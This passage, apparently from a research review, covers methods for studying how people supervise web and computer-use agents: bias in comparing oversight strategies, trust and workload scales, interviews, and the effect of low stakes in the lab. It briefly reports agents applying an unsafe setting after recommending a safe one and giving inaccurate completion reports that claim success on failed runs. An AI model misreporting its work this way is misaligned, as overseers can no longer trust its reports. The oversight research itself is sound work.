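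Live sites seldom allow any of this. Researchers can reload a lender's form, but they can't restore the lender's database or take back a Social Security number once it has been submitted. Canale and Soulis also check that every earlier step produces the same output, and a page with a changing advertisement or price would fail that check. Replays are more practical for tasks that only involve reading information, though each replay still sends real requests and the page may change between replays.

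### Why a designer might still want the success rate

Designers could object to all of these remedies on the grounds that their users will meet whatever problems the chosen strategy leaves, so the success rate on those problems is the one that matters. This objection has some merit. If plan review leaves 60 problems and people catch 24, the designers know that 60% of the remaining problems get through and that they need better warnings while the agent is working.

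The rate is therefore a valid description of each strategy, but the difference between two such rates is weak evidence about people's ability. In the example, a designer who reads the drop from 50% to 40% as a loss of vigilance might add reminders to pay attention, even though the rate fell because the easy problems were gone. A designer who chooses the strategy with the higher rate would choose the one with 45 harms instead of the one with 36.

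Clinical researchers deal with this by stating the question first. A guideline published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends defining a treatment's effect to reflect the clinical question about events after treatment starts, such as a patient stopping the drug or dying. Researchers studying oversight could similarly state whether they want to know how many harms reach users, how many of the remaining problems people catch, or whether a strategy makes people better at catching the same problem.

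### Exposure and correction on the live web

Chen and colleagues conclude that oversight strategies affected people's exposure to problematic actions more reliably than their ability to correct them. Exposure can be measured in every episode, so assigning strategies fairly guards that comparison against bias. People can only correct a problematic action if one occurs, and the strategies affected which episodes had one, so the comparison of correction rates can be biased even when the assignment is fair.

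Suppose the success rate under action approval is 50%, as before. Three quite different effects of plan review would give these results:

| What plan review does | Problems left | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 30 easy problems and leaves ability unchanged | 60 hard | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Removes 30 easy problems and raises success on hard ones from 40% to 50% | 60 hard | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Removes 30 hard problems and leaves ability unchanged | 30 easy, 30 hard | 33 of 60 (55%) |

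In the second row, people get better at catching hard problems, but the overall success rate is the same as under action approval. A researcher would see a clear effect on exposure and none on correction. In the third row, the success rate rises although nobody has improved. The pattern Chen and colleagues report could therefore arise whether or not plans helped people correct mistakes.

The finding still describes what happened during the sessions. The study's qualitative findings also separately support its advice to bring risky moments to people's attention. To test the claim about ability, researchers could compare success on the same planted mistakes under all four strategies, using mistakes that reviewing a plan can't remove.

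## Ratings of workload, trust, control and usability

Researchers ask participants to rate workload, trust, control and usability because logs don't record how people experience working with an agent. For example, a participant can catch every mistake the agent makes and still find the job exhausting. It is easy to confuse workload with time spent, trust with reliance, the feeling of control with actual control, and usability with usefulness.

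### Workload and time

Workload is how demanding a person finds a task. Approving twenty form fields in two minutes may well be more demanding than watching an agent scroll for ten minutes. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which researchers developed for aerospace in the 1970s and 1980s. It covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Advising Agent for Service-Providing Live-Chat Operators* (2021) reprints a version in which participants answer questions such as "How mentally demanding was the task?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

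An interface can have lower workload ratings than another but longer intervention times, as in *Task-State Governance* (2026). Its 37 participants supervised an agent through both an ordinary chat window and TaskVM, an interface that shows the agent's goals in editable fields and has a button for undoing the agent's work. The agent's steps came from recordings, so they did not depend on the interface. Mean workload was 29.8 with TaskVM and 39.1 with chat, but the median time to intervene was 85 seconds with TaskVM and 66 with chat. Neither difference was statistically significant.

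The average of the six ratings also doesn't show which of them changed most. Physical demand fell the furthest, from 31 to 18, and was the only rating with a significant difference. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that supervision had become mentally easier, but the evidence for that was much weaker.

Critics doubt that NASA-TLX measures one well-defined thing. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Their experiment produced little evidence that NASA-TLX agreed with a newer questionnaire, or that either was sensitive to the differences that matter in human-computer interaction research. Matthews (2019) suggests that workload ratings may describe how people see themselves and relate only loosely to how they process a task. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025),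 an expert review, gives NASA-TLX 38% on a checklist for questionnaire development.

In the full procedure, participants also judge which of the six sources contributed most to their workload. The TaskVM researchers skipped this step. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) defends the questionnaire but argues that researchers lose information when they leave the step out. At a minimum, researchers should report all six ratings separately.

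### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the agent will do the task properly, while reliance is using the agent's work without checking it. People can rely on an agent they don't trust. In preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular AI users described accepting work unchecked because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that oversight varied with risk, task complexity and time pressure as well as trust.

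Usage counts are a poor substitute for trust ratings. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) measured reliance by counting people's messages to an assistant, and acknowledges that the count can't separate careful use from casual use.

The most common trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". *Trust in Automation* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) criticizes the researchers for turning the single words they had tested into statements without reporting how, and possibly never testing the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings (*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*). Later statistical tests also suggest that it measures trust and distrust as two separate things, so a single total can be misleading.

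*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the “Trust in Automated Systems Scale”* (2025) warns that changing parts of a validated survey can easily invalidate it. The TaskVM researchers measured trust with two adapted items rather than the full scale. Their scores, 5.5 out of 7 for TaskVM and 4.4 for chat, are still informative about the two interfaces, but readers can't compare them with scores from studies that used the full scale.

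### Felt control and actual control

Felt control is how far people believe they can direct the agent, and actual control is whether their interventions work. No questionnaire for felt control is as widely used as NASA-TLX is for workload, so researchers often write their own. In *Task-State Governance*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they could influence the agent, stop and redirect it, correct its errors, and control it overall. The average rating was 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat. Such items fit the system being studied, but nobody knows how they relate to other measures of control.

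The researchers also scored whether each participant's intervention had achieved the required result by the end of the task. The success rate was the same under both interfaces, at 18 of 35 scored attempts, but the individual results are very strange. Eighteen people succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 succeeded only with chat, one succeeded with neither, and nobody succeeded with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, the chance of no overlap would be about one in a billion. The equal success rates may therefore not be reliable evidence that people felt more in control without being so.

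A feature of the study design probably determined who succeeded. For example, 19 people used TaskVM first and 18 used chat first, so the success rates would look almost the same if people could succeed only in their second session. The paper treats these rates as a check on the procedure rather than as a result. They are weak evidence that TaskVM gave people no more actual control than chat.

### Usability and usefulness

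Usability is how easy a system is to use, and usefulness is how much it helps with the job. The System Usability Scale has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which participants rate from 1 to 5. Researchers convert the ratings to a score from 0 to 100, which is easy to mistake for a percentage. Half the statements are positive and half are negative, so a participant who gives every statement the same rating scores 50.

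A high score on the System Usability Scale doesn't show that an interface helps people supervise an agent. None of the scale's ten statements is about finding the agent's mistakes, and one is "I felt very confident using the system", so an interface that makes people overconfident could score higher.

### Confidence without accuracy

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this kind of confidence directly in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI. Its interface shows a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots.

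In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and then one of their own. They and the agent failed to add a pizza to a cart in only one of nine attempts, but they got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12. In six of those attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it", which describes reliance more than trust. Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive.

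The second study tested three shorter displays for finished tasks. The researchers made them by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps
- a written summary with links to screenshots
- a "specification", which listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. On average, participants ranked the original trace last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking answers put it first.

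For the third study, the researchers combined the trace with the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark, yellow question mark or red cross, based on the agent's own account of whether it had met the requirement. If the agent wrongly reported success, the participant therefore saw a green check mark. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot.

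Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original trace and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they identified an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
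| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants made 48 judgments with each version, so the gain in accuracy is two more correct judgments. The published averages imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. They rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the redesigned one, which accounts for the whole gain. The redesign may have helped them find errors faster, but the confidence interval for that effect includes zero.

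Participants were also more confident in their mistakes. That result is based on 11 wrong answers accepted with each version, and its interval barely excludes zero. It is consistent with *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers were highly confident about most of the defects they missed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, which could be tested with a version that omits them.

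### HANSEL: evidence people can click on

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes software that picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer and reopens them with the same searches and filters, so that people can explore them and correct mistakes. It highlights the relevant parts in red. The software found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence.

Fourteen participants checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and submitted what they believed was the correct answer. They alternated between HANSEL and a chat interface with links to sources. In both, they could view the full list of the agent's steps.

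| | Chat with links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Average time for correct answers | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

Confidence and accuracy both rose, but only the rise in confidence was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001, against *p* = 0.29 for accuracy). The four extra correct answers could reflect a real improvement or chance. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it's unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. They observed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

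The time saving is more convincing because the researchers found nearly the same effect across all 112 answers as for the correct answers alone. Comparing only correct answers risks the selection bias described earlier. Participants also reported less effort with HANSEL, but the researchers tested this only for correct answers.

Ratings of usefulness rose more than measured performance. Participants' average rating of how well the interface helped them identify potential problems was 2.6 out of 5 with chat and 4.0 with HANSEL. When the agent was wrong, participants gave only two more correct answers out of 28 with HANSEL.

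### When higher trust is worse

Trust is calibrated if it is higher where the agent is more reliable. An average trust score can't show this. Suppose an agent handles 95% of loan quotes correctly but only 60% of hotel bookings. People rate their trust in it from 1 to 7 for each type of task, using one of two interfaces:

| | Agent's success rate | Trust with interface A | Trust with interface B |
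|---|---|---|---|
| Loan quotes | 95% | 6 | 6 |
| Hotel bookings | 60% | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 77.5% | 4.5 | 6 |

Suppose also that people check the agent's work only where their trust is below 4, and that checking catches 80% of mistakes. In 100 tasks of each type, the agent makes 5 mistakes on loans and 40 on hotels. Users of interface A check the hotel bookings and miss 8 mistakes, so 13 remain, including the 5 on loans. Users of interface B check nothing, so all 45 remain. Average trust is higher with interface B, and its users do 100 fewer checks, but more than three times as many mistakes remain.

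To measure calibration, researchers need episodes in which the agent does well and episodes in which it does badly, with a confidence rating for each. They can then take participants' average confidence in the right answers they accepted and subtract their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the difference was 1.4 points with the original trace (5.05 − 3.64) and −0.1 with the redesigned one (4.71 − 4.82). Participants' confidence therefore helped indicate whether an answer was right with the original trace but not with the redesign, although there were so few wrong answers that chance may have had a large effect on these figures.

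These ratings show whether participants are more confident where they should be, but not whether they are overconfident overall, because a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking for a percentage. *Task-State Governance* asked for one before sets of three questions about the state of the task. With chat, participants were 70.8% confident on average, and 45.0% of them answered all three questions correctly. With TaskVM, the figures were 70.4% and 57.1%. The paper describes this as a fall in overconfidence from 26 to 13 points.

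But participants gave one rating for all three questions, and some may have meant that they expected to get about 70% of them right. If so, their ratings should be compared with accuracy on individual questions, which was 73% with chat and 85% with TaskVM. By that comparison, chat users were almost perfectly calibrated and TaskVM users were underconfident by about 14 points. Asking "How likely is it that all three of your answers are correct?" would remove the ambiguity.

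### Threats to ratings, and remedies

One bad run can determine a participant's rating. Suppose participants give a trust rating of 6 after a smooth run and 3 after a visible failure, whichever strategy they use. With 12 people per strategy, three extra failures in one group lower its average by 0.75 points, and an imbalance of that size can easily arise by chance. Giving everyone the same recorded runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, prevents this imbalance. On live sites, researchers can collect a few trust ratings before the task, at fixed checkpoints and after controlled failures, as Chiatti and colleagues suggest.

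People also rate an interface by comparison with the last one they used. All the HANSEL participants had used conversational AI before, yet they rated the chat interface only 2.9 out of 5 for being easy to learn and use, compared with 4.7 for HANSEL. They rated chat at the end, after switching back and forth between the two. Researchers should collect ratings for each condition before participants see the next one, and check whether the difference remains when they compare only the first condition each person used. In the TaskVM study, TaskVM's workload advantage over chat was 11.5 points for people who used TaskVM first and 6.9 for those who used chat first.

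Participants may want to please the researchers, especially if they can tell which system the researchers built. This could have raised the ratings of both HANSEL and TaskVM. A researcher was present throughout the HANSEL sessions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that perceived usefulness may be open to this bias. They therefore also checked the recordings, which showed that participants used the evidence pages in all 56 HANSEL trials. Researchers can also address this bias by giving the systems neutral names, making them look equally finished, having someone outside the team run the sessions, and collecting ratings anonymously.

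The more scales a study tests, the more likely it is to find a difference on at least one of them by chance. With six independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. *Task-State Governance* reports six main scales with uncorrected p-values. Holm's method corrects for multiple tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. After this correction, trust (0.003 × 6 = 0.018) and felt control (0.005 × 5 = 0.025) remain significant, but satisfaction (0.022 × 4 ≈ 0.09) does not. A simpler approach is to name one main scale before the study starts.

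Averaging ratings assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose everyone rates system A as 4 out of 5, while half rate system B as 3 and half as 5. The averages are equal, but if going from 4 to 5 reflects a bigger change in opinion than going from 3 to 4, the average opinion of B is higher. Researchers should publish the full distribution of answers and use a statistical model for ordered categories. They can also count how many people rated each system higher. In the TaskVM study, 22 people reported more control with TaskVM and 13 reported more with chat. A test that uses only those counts gives *p* = 0.18, while the published test, which also uses the size of each difference, gives *p* = 0.005. The count-based test is less sensitive, but the gap shows how much the result depends on treating those sizes as comparable.

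Small samples are especially unreliable for claims that trust depends on context. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 students use the agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Average trust was lowest, at 3.1 out of 5, for writing and sending an email to a professor. They suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. This is plausible, but only one task involved sending an email, so something else about that task, such as the quality of the agent's draft, could have lowered trust. The ratings also show that trust varied between tasks, but they don't show that it followed the agent's reliability.

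Chen and colleagues found that differences in trust between oversight strategies depended on context, but this result should be interpreted cautiously. In a balanced design with two strategies and two contexts, the standard error for a change in the strategy's effect between contexts is twice that for its average effect. Detecting a change as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many participants. Researchers should specify in advance which contexts they expect to matter, use several tasks for each, and try to replicate any surprising result with new participants.

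## Interviews, and joining them to logs and ratings

A log can show that a participant let the agent send a Social Security number, but researchers have to ask the participant why. The reason matters because someone who didn't see the agent fill in the box needs different help from someone who thought the lender required the number. A participant who knew the number was optional and decided that sharing it was fine may need no help, and more warnings would only annoy them.

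### When to ask

When participants think aloud while the agent works, researchers hear their thoughts before the participants forget or revise them. But talking may change how closely people watch the agent, depending largely on the instructions they are given. In the meta-analysis *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive* (2011), Fox, Ericsson and Best separated studies in which people only voiced their thoughts from studies in which they also had to explain them. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) summarize the results in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*. In 47 studies, voicing thoughts made people slower but did not otherwise affect their performance. In 27 studies that asked for explanations, verbalizing accounted for an average of 24% of the variation in performance. Explaining usually improved performance, according to Double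 and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Repeatedly asking participants "Why did you let it do that?" may therefore make them more careful than they would normally be.

Even simple thinking aloud could interfere with supervision, which requires people to react in time. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break number codes while responding to frequent interruptions, and the half who thought aloud took longer to respond. A participant who is talking when the agent goes wrong might press "pause" too late. Silence is also hard to interpret, because people can only voice thoughts they are aware of. A participant who says nothing as the agent fills in the box may have missed it or found it too routine to think about.

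An interview after each task doesn't disturb that task but can affect the next one. A participant who is asked about optional fields after the loan task learns what to look for on the hotel site. "What did the agent do?" is a safer question because it reveals less. Even ratings can have an effect. In one experiment that Double and Birney describe, rating confidence after each reasoning puzzle improved the performance of people who were confident in their reasoning and impaired that of people who weren't.

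Participants can also comment on a recording of their session. *I see an IC* (2024), on how people analyze computer chips, cites evidence that people recall more when the recording shows their eye movements, although the gaze marker distracts some of them. In a supervision study, the recording also shows participants what they missed. If the interviewer pauses at the optional box and asks "Did you notice this?", some will say yes to avoid looking careless. It is better to pause the recording at several moments, mostly harmless ones, and ask what the participant was thinking before pointing anything out.

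An interview at the end of the session can't influence any episode, but by then participants may confuse the episodes or reinterpret them. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that failing a task in the first round "made me think there might be a trap". This helps explain their behavior in the second round, but their account of the first round is less reliable because they gave it after learning that they had missed something.

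### How reliable the answers are

People can sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which collected people's thoughts during conversations with AI models, therefore treats those thoughts as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred".

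Some self-reports are still informative. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were a better guide than their confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. Part of this difference may arise because people who had just found a defect knew their checking had worked. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. An interviewer will therefore probably learn more by asking someone "Did you watch this episode more closely than the last one?" than by comparing different people's ratings of how closely they watched.

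The agent's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to mention what led to its action either. As noted earlier, Shayegani and colleagues saw agents recommend a safe setting and then apply an unsafe one. *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm system for computer-use agents, found that agents' completion reports were unreliable on unsuccessful runs. If an agent writes that it filled in the box because the lender required the number, researchers can test this by making the word "optional" more prominent and running the agent again.

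The text can still help predict failures, and *CURA* combines it with other signals to do so. It may also influence participants, but only if they read it. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's reasoning or gave up on it because it was too long or took too much attention.

### A researcher playing the agent

*Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Wizard-of-Oz study of what people want from these agents. The 20 participants, all employees of a large technology company, typed requests for an agent on a vacation rental site or in an online shop. The researcher playing the agent did one task correctly, got stuck in a loop on another and made a wrong selection on a third, such as booking the wrong dates. Other tasks were ambiguous, or led to a payment or a chat with customer service.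 Participants could press a button to interrupt the agent, and the researcher asked for their reactions along the way.

Participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions, but generally said they would be unlikely to watch closely in real life because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. One called the interrupt button "definitely not enough" for a user who isn't watching. Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible and to explain its choices, but not its obvious clicks. Some always wanted to see a plan, to check that the agent had understood them, while others thought plans were useful only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. Even for a low-stakes task like registering a bus card, one participant would want the agent to go step by step, simply because they had never done it themselves.

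These are good ideas for designers to test, but most are predictions about what people would want or do. The study is also poorly suited to comparing types of risk. According to the paper's task lists, only the rental site involved a payment and only the shop involved contacting someone, so the type of risk varied together with the website and the participants.

A human stand-in can make a chosen mistake on cue, which is convenient for interviews, but can't show which mistakes a real agent makes or how often. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their setup may not reproduce a real model's performance, delays or perception of the page. Their scripted errors were also fairly easy to understand, such as searching for a yellow tablet without success. A real agent can fail in stranger ways and then report success, and people may find it harder to recognize these failures or explain their reactions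 to them.

### From transcripts to themes

To find themes in interviews, researchers code the transcripts, which means attaching short labels, such as "thought the field was required", to passages. A codebook defines each label and gives examples. Cheng and colleagues used their own list of 21 design topics as a codebook. The first author applied it to 612 quotations and looked for new topics, but found none. The second author reviewed 103 of the quotations and would have coded 19 differently. After discussing those 19, the two authors changed the coding of one.

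This is a weak check because the second author could see the first author's labels. The sample also contained only quotations that the first author had already assigned to a topic, so it was unlikely to reveal topics missing from the list. The paper concludes that all 21 topics are important to users, but one of them, safety, had only three quotations.

Independent coding is a stronger test. For *Looks Fine to Me*, a second author separately coded about a quarter of the data on how participants instructed the agent and tested its code. The coders agreed 75% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it makes sense only for labels that have an order. Labels such as "asks for an explanation" and "asks for a correction" have no obvious order, so the figure is hard to interpret.

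Researchers disagree about whether interview coding needs agreement statistics. In one tradition, codes are measurements that any trained coder should be able to reproduce. In another, coding is interpretation, and two people who agree may just share the same assumptions. *Qualitative research reporting in genetic counseling*, a review of published studies, criticizes papers for mixing up the two traditions' quality checks.

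In studies of oversight, how researchers check their coding should depend on how they use the codes. If they report counts, such as that 9 of 14 people who missed the box thought the number was required, they need independent coders. If they use interviews to develop an explanation that they will test later, they can omit an agreement statistic, but they should publish the passages behind each theme.

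Either way, researchers should look for negative cases, which are episodes that don't fit the theme. If the theme is that people miss risky steps because they are reading the agent's commentary, the negative cases are episodes where someone read the commentary and still caught the step, or ignored it and missed the step anyway. If there are many of either kind, the theme needs revision.

Interviews can also reveal work that is missing from session logs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they do some of their oversight before giving the agent a task, when they configure it. A log that starts with the first request would not include this work. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and all 17 used agents at least weekly, so the study shows that some developers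 do this work, but not how common it is.

### Joining the strands

Researchers can collect logs, ratings and interviews over the same period and then compare them, which *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research* calls a convergent design. They can also use one kind of data to plan how they collect the next, which Fetters, Curry and Creswell call "building". In an explanatory sequential design, interviews come after the quantitative data and help explain them. In an exploratory sequential design, interviews come first and help researchers decide what to measure.

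Choosing interviewees by their log behavior is a simple form of building. After 48 sessions, researchers could interview some people who looked at the optional box but didn't pause, some who never looked at it, some who stopped the agent in time, and some who stopped an acceptable action. *Integrating quantitative and qualitative data and findings when undertaking randomised controlled trials* describes a similar technique, comparing what participants say according to their measured response to the trial. Choosing interviewees this way provides more information about rare behavior than choosing them at random, but percentages from the sample don't describe all 48 participants. The interviews should follow within a day or so, before people forget.

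Researchers can combine interviews, logs and ratings in a joint display, a table or figure that sets different kinds of evidence side by side. A study of oversight needs one row per episode, because a participant's average rating can't be traced to a particular episode.

The reporting guideline GRAMMS (Good Reporting of A Mixed Methods Study), published in 2008 for health research, asks researchers to describe six things:

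- why they mixed methods
- the purpose, priority and order of the methods
- the sampling, data collection and analysis for each method
- where and how they integrated the methods, and who took part in this
- any limits that one method placed on another
- what they learned from combining them

The fifth item is easy to overlook. If participants thought aloud, for example, readers need to know that doing so may have delayed the interventions recorded in the log.

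### One participant, three accounts

Suppose a participant supervises an agent in three episodes. She rates her control after each one, and an interviewer goes through the recordings with her at the end. In every episode, the agent does something problematic and she doesn't correct it.

| Episode | Log | Felt control (1 to 7) | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | The agent fills in the optional Social Security field in one step. The field is on screen for 0.4 seconds. No pause. | 6 | "I watched it type the number. Lenders need that." |
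| Second lender | The same kind of field is on screen for 9 seconds. She pauses, opens the help text and resumes. | 3 | "It said optional, but I thought I'd get a better rate." |
| Hotel | The agent leaves travel insurance selected. She pauses on the payment page and resumes. | 6 | "I was checking the dates. What insurance?" |

Judging from the log alone, the participant appears to have had one lapse of attention and made two deliberate approvals. Her rating for control was lowest with the second lender, although she examined that step most carefully. In the interview, she says she saw the agent enter both numbers.

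Her account of the first episode conflicts with the log. The agent didn't type the number, and 0.4 seconds is very little time to notice and read a field. She may have seen the number later on a summary page, or worked out what had happened when the interviewer asked. She may also have glimpsed the filled-in field and used "type" loosely. She probably didn't see it in time, but the evidence is inconclusive. A request for confirmation would help either way, as long as it states that the number is optional.

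With the second lender, she saw the field and judged the disclosure acceptable. Her low rating may mean she felt pressured to give the number, which the interviewer should ask about. If the number doesn't affect the rate, she based her decision on a false belief, and the interface should correct that belief instead of showing a more prominent warning. At the hotel, she paused for an unrelated reason and missed the insurance, so highlighting preselected extras might help. The three episodes have the same outcome but call for different remedies. A second researcher should interpret the table independently, and both should be able to mark an episode as unresolved.

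Interviews, logs and ratings that seem to conflict may measure different things. Chiatti and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in an AI system and say how they would delegate a similar task in future. In 172 of 217 high-trust trials (79%), people said they would check the AI's work or do without it. At lower trust, they said so in 172 of 175 trials (98%). High trust and caution about delegating therefore often occur together, and finding both doesn't mean that either measure is wrong.

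### Did people intervene because the risk was legible?

Chen and colleagues compared four oversight strategies and concluded from qualitative evidence that intervention depended both on the controls people had and on whether risky moments became "legible as requiring judgment" while the agent was running. A moment is legible in this sense if people can tell in time to act that they have a decision to make.

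Interviews can support the first part of this conclusion well, because a few well-documented cases are enough to refute the idea that controls alone guarantee intervention. For example, a participant might have a working pause button, know how to use it and have enough time, but let a risky step pass because it looked routine. Interviews can also show what made other moments stand out, such as an unexpected price.

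Interviews are much weaker evidence for the causal claim that legibility led people to intervene. People who intervened may remember the moment as more obvious than it was. Moments that stand out may also be more serious or last longer, and either could explain the intervention. The argument becomes circular if researchers call a moment legible because someone intervened. To avoid this, coders could rate each moment's legibility from a clip that ends before the participant reacts.

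*Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* points out that a mixed-methods study yields no more knowledge than two separate studies if its qualitative and quantitative data aren't integrated. Suppose a paper first reports how often people intervened and then quotes participants on what caught their attention. Readers will probably take the quotations as an explanation of the numbers, although nobody has checked whether people intervened more often in the episodes with legible moments. Matching the quotations to the interventions episode by episode would show whether legibility and intervention go together, but not whether one caused the other.

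*Looks Fine to Me* comes close to an experiment on legibility because it includes both silent and visible defects. But a visible defect not only helped programmers recognize that a decision was needed, it also stopped them from finishing and gave them the answer, so the study can't separate the effect of that recognition from the effect of the other help.

A better experiment would keep the agent's action, its timing and the controls the same, and vary only what the screen shows. One group could see the agent fill in the optional box with no added cue. A second could see a colored frame around the box, and a third the same frame with the words "Your decision: this field is optional". Suppose 30% of the first group intervene, 45% of the second and 65% of the third. The first increase would come from drawing attention to the box, and the second from making clear that it calls for a decision.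 The study would need a little over 90 participants per group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 45% and 65%. The researchers would also need to put frames and similar messages on some harmless fields, to measure false interventions.

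## Stakes, planted attacks and who takes part

People who supervise an agent in a study know they are in a study. In the loan example, the Social Security number may be invented, a researcher may be in the next room, and problems may occur in most episodes. At home, people use their real number with nobody watching, and the agent may work for months without a serious mistake. A success rate measured in the laboratory may therefore be a poor predictor of how well people protect themselves at home.

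### How a study differs from home use

| In the study | Likely effect on interventions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal data and money | Fewer | A mistake costs the participant nothing |
| An instruction to supervise | More | At home, people often do something else while the agent works |
| A researcher watching | Unclear | Participants try harder, but may assume the researcher won't let anything bad happen |
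| An unfamiliar tool | Unclear | Newcomers are wary, but don't know the controls or what normal behavior looks like |
| Short sessions | More | Participants have little time to get bored or to see the agent succeed repeatedly |
| Frequent problems | More | Participants learn to expect them |

The preliminary interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* support several of these rows. One person stopped checking an AI system's work after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, which few people would do in a laboratory. A third became more careful after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. These are the recollections of 12 people, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

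Researchers can't add up the rows to get a correction, because nobody knows how large each effect is for web agents. Comparisons between oversight strategies are safer, but only if the effects are about equal under each strategy. Using invented money may have little effect when the agent stops and waits for approval, since the participant has to answer anyway. It may have a much larger effect in a watch mode, where only the participant's own concern keeps them looking at the screen. Low stakes could then make approval look better relative to watching than it would be at home.

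### Role-play and real accounts

Security researchers have tested the effect of invented data directly. In *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to do five online banking tasks. One group played a doctor with a test account. A second group played the same doctor but was given an extra paragraph saying that he wanted to keep his password out of the wrong hands. The third group used their own accounts.

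During the last three tasks, the researchers made the signs of an attack increasingly obvious. They first removed the browser's indicators of a secure connection, then a personal picture that the bank tells customers to look for before logging in. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised against continuing. At each stage, they recorded whether the participant still entered the password.

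All 63 people with usable results entered it when the signs of a secure connection were missing, and 58 of 60 did so without the picture. The groups differed mainly in their response to the warning page:

| Group | Entered the password despite the warning |
|---|---|
| Played a role | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Played a role, told to care about security | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Used their own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

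Schechter and colleagues compared the groups by how many signs of attack each person ignored. The people using their own accounts behaved more securely than the two role-playing groups combined (*p* = 0.037). But the fairest test of real stakes compares them only with the first role-playing group, because neither of these groups had been told anything about security. That difference was not significant (*p* = 0.184). On the warning page alone, the gap between these two groups was 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +50, which is consistent with no effect or a very large one.

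Missing data make the size of the effect even less certain. Three more people in the own-account group said they had entered their passwords after the warning, but the software had not recorded it, so the researchers left them out. The group's rate rises to 44% if all three did enter their passwords and falls to 32% if none did. The rate for all role-players was 63%, so the gap could be from 19 to 31 percentage points before allowing for chance.

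People who read the extra paragraph about security weren't more careful, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. This is a reason not to assume that participants will supervise the agent closely just because they are asked to.

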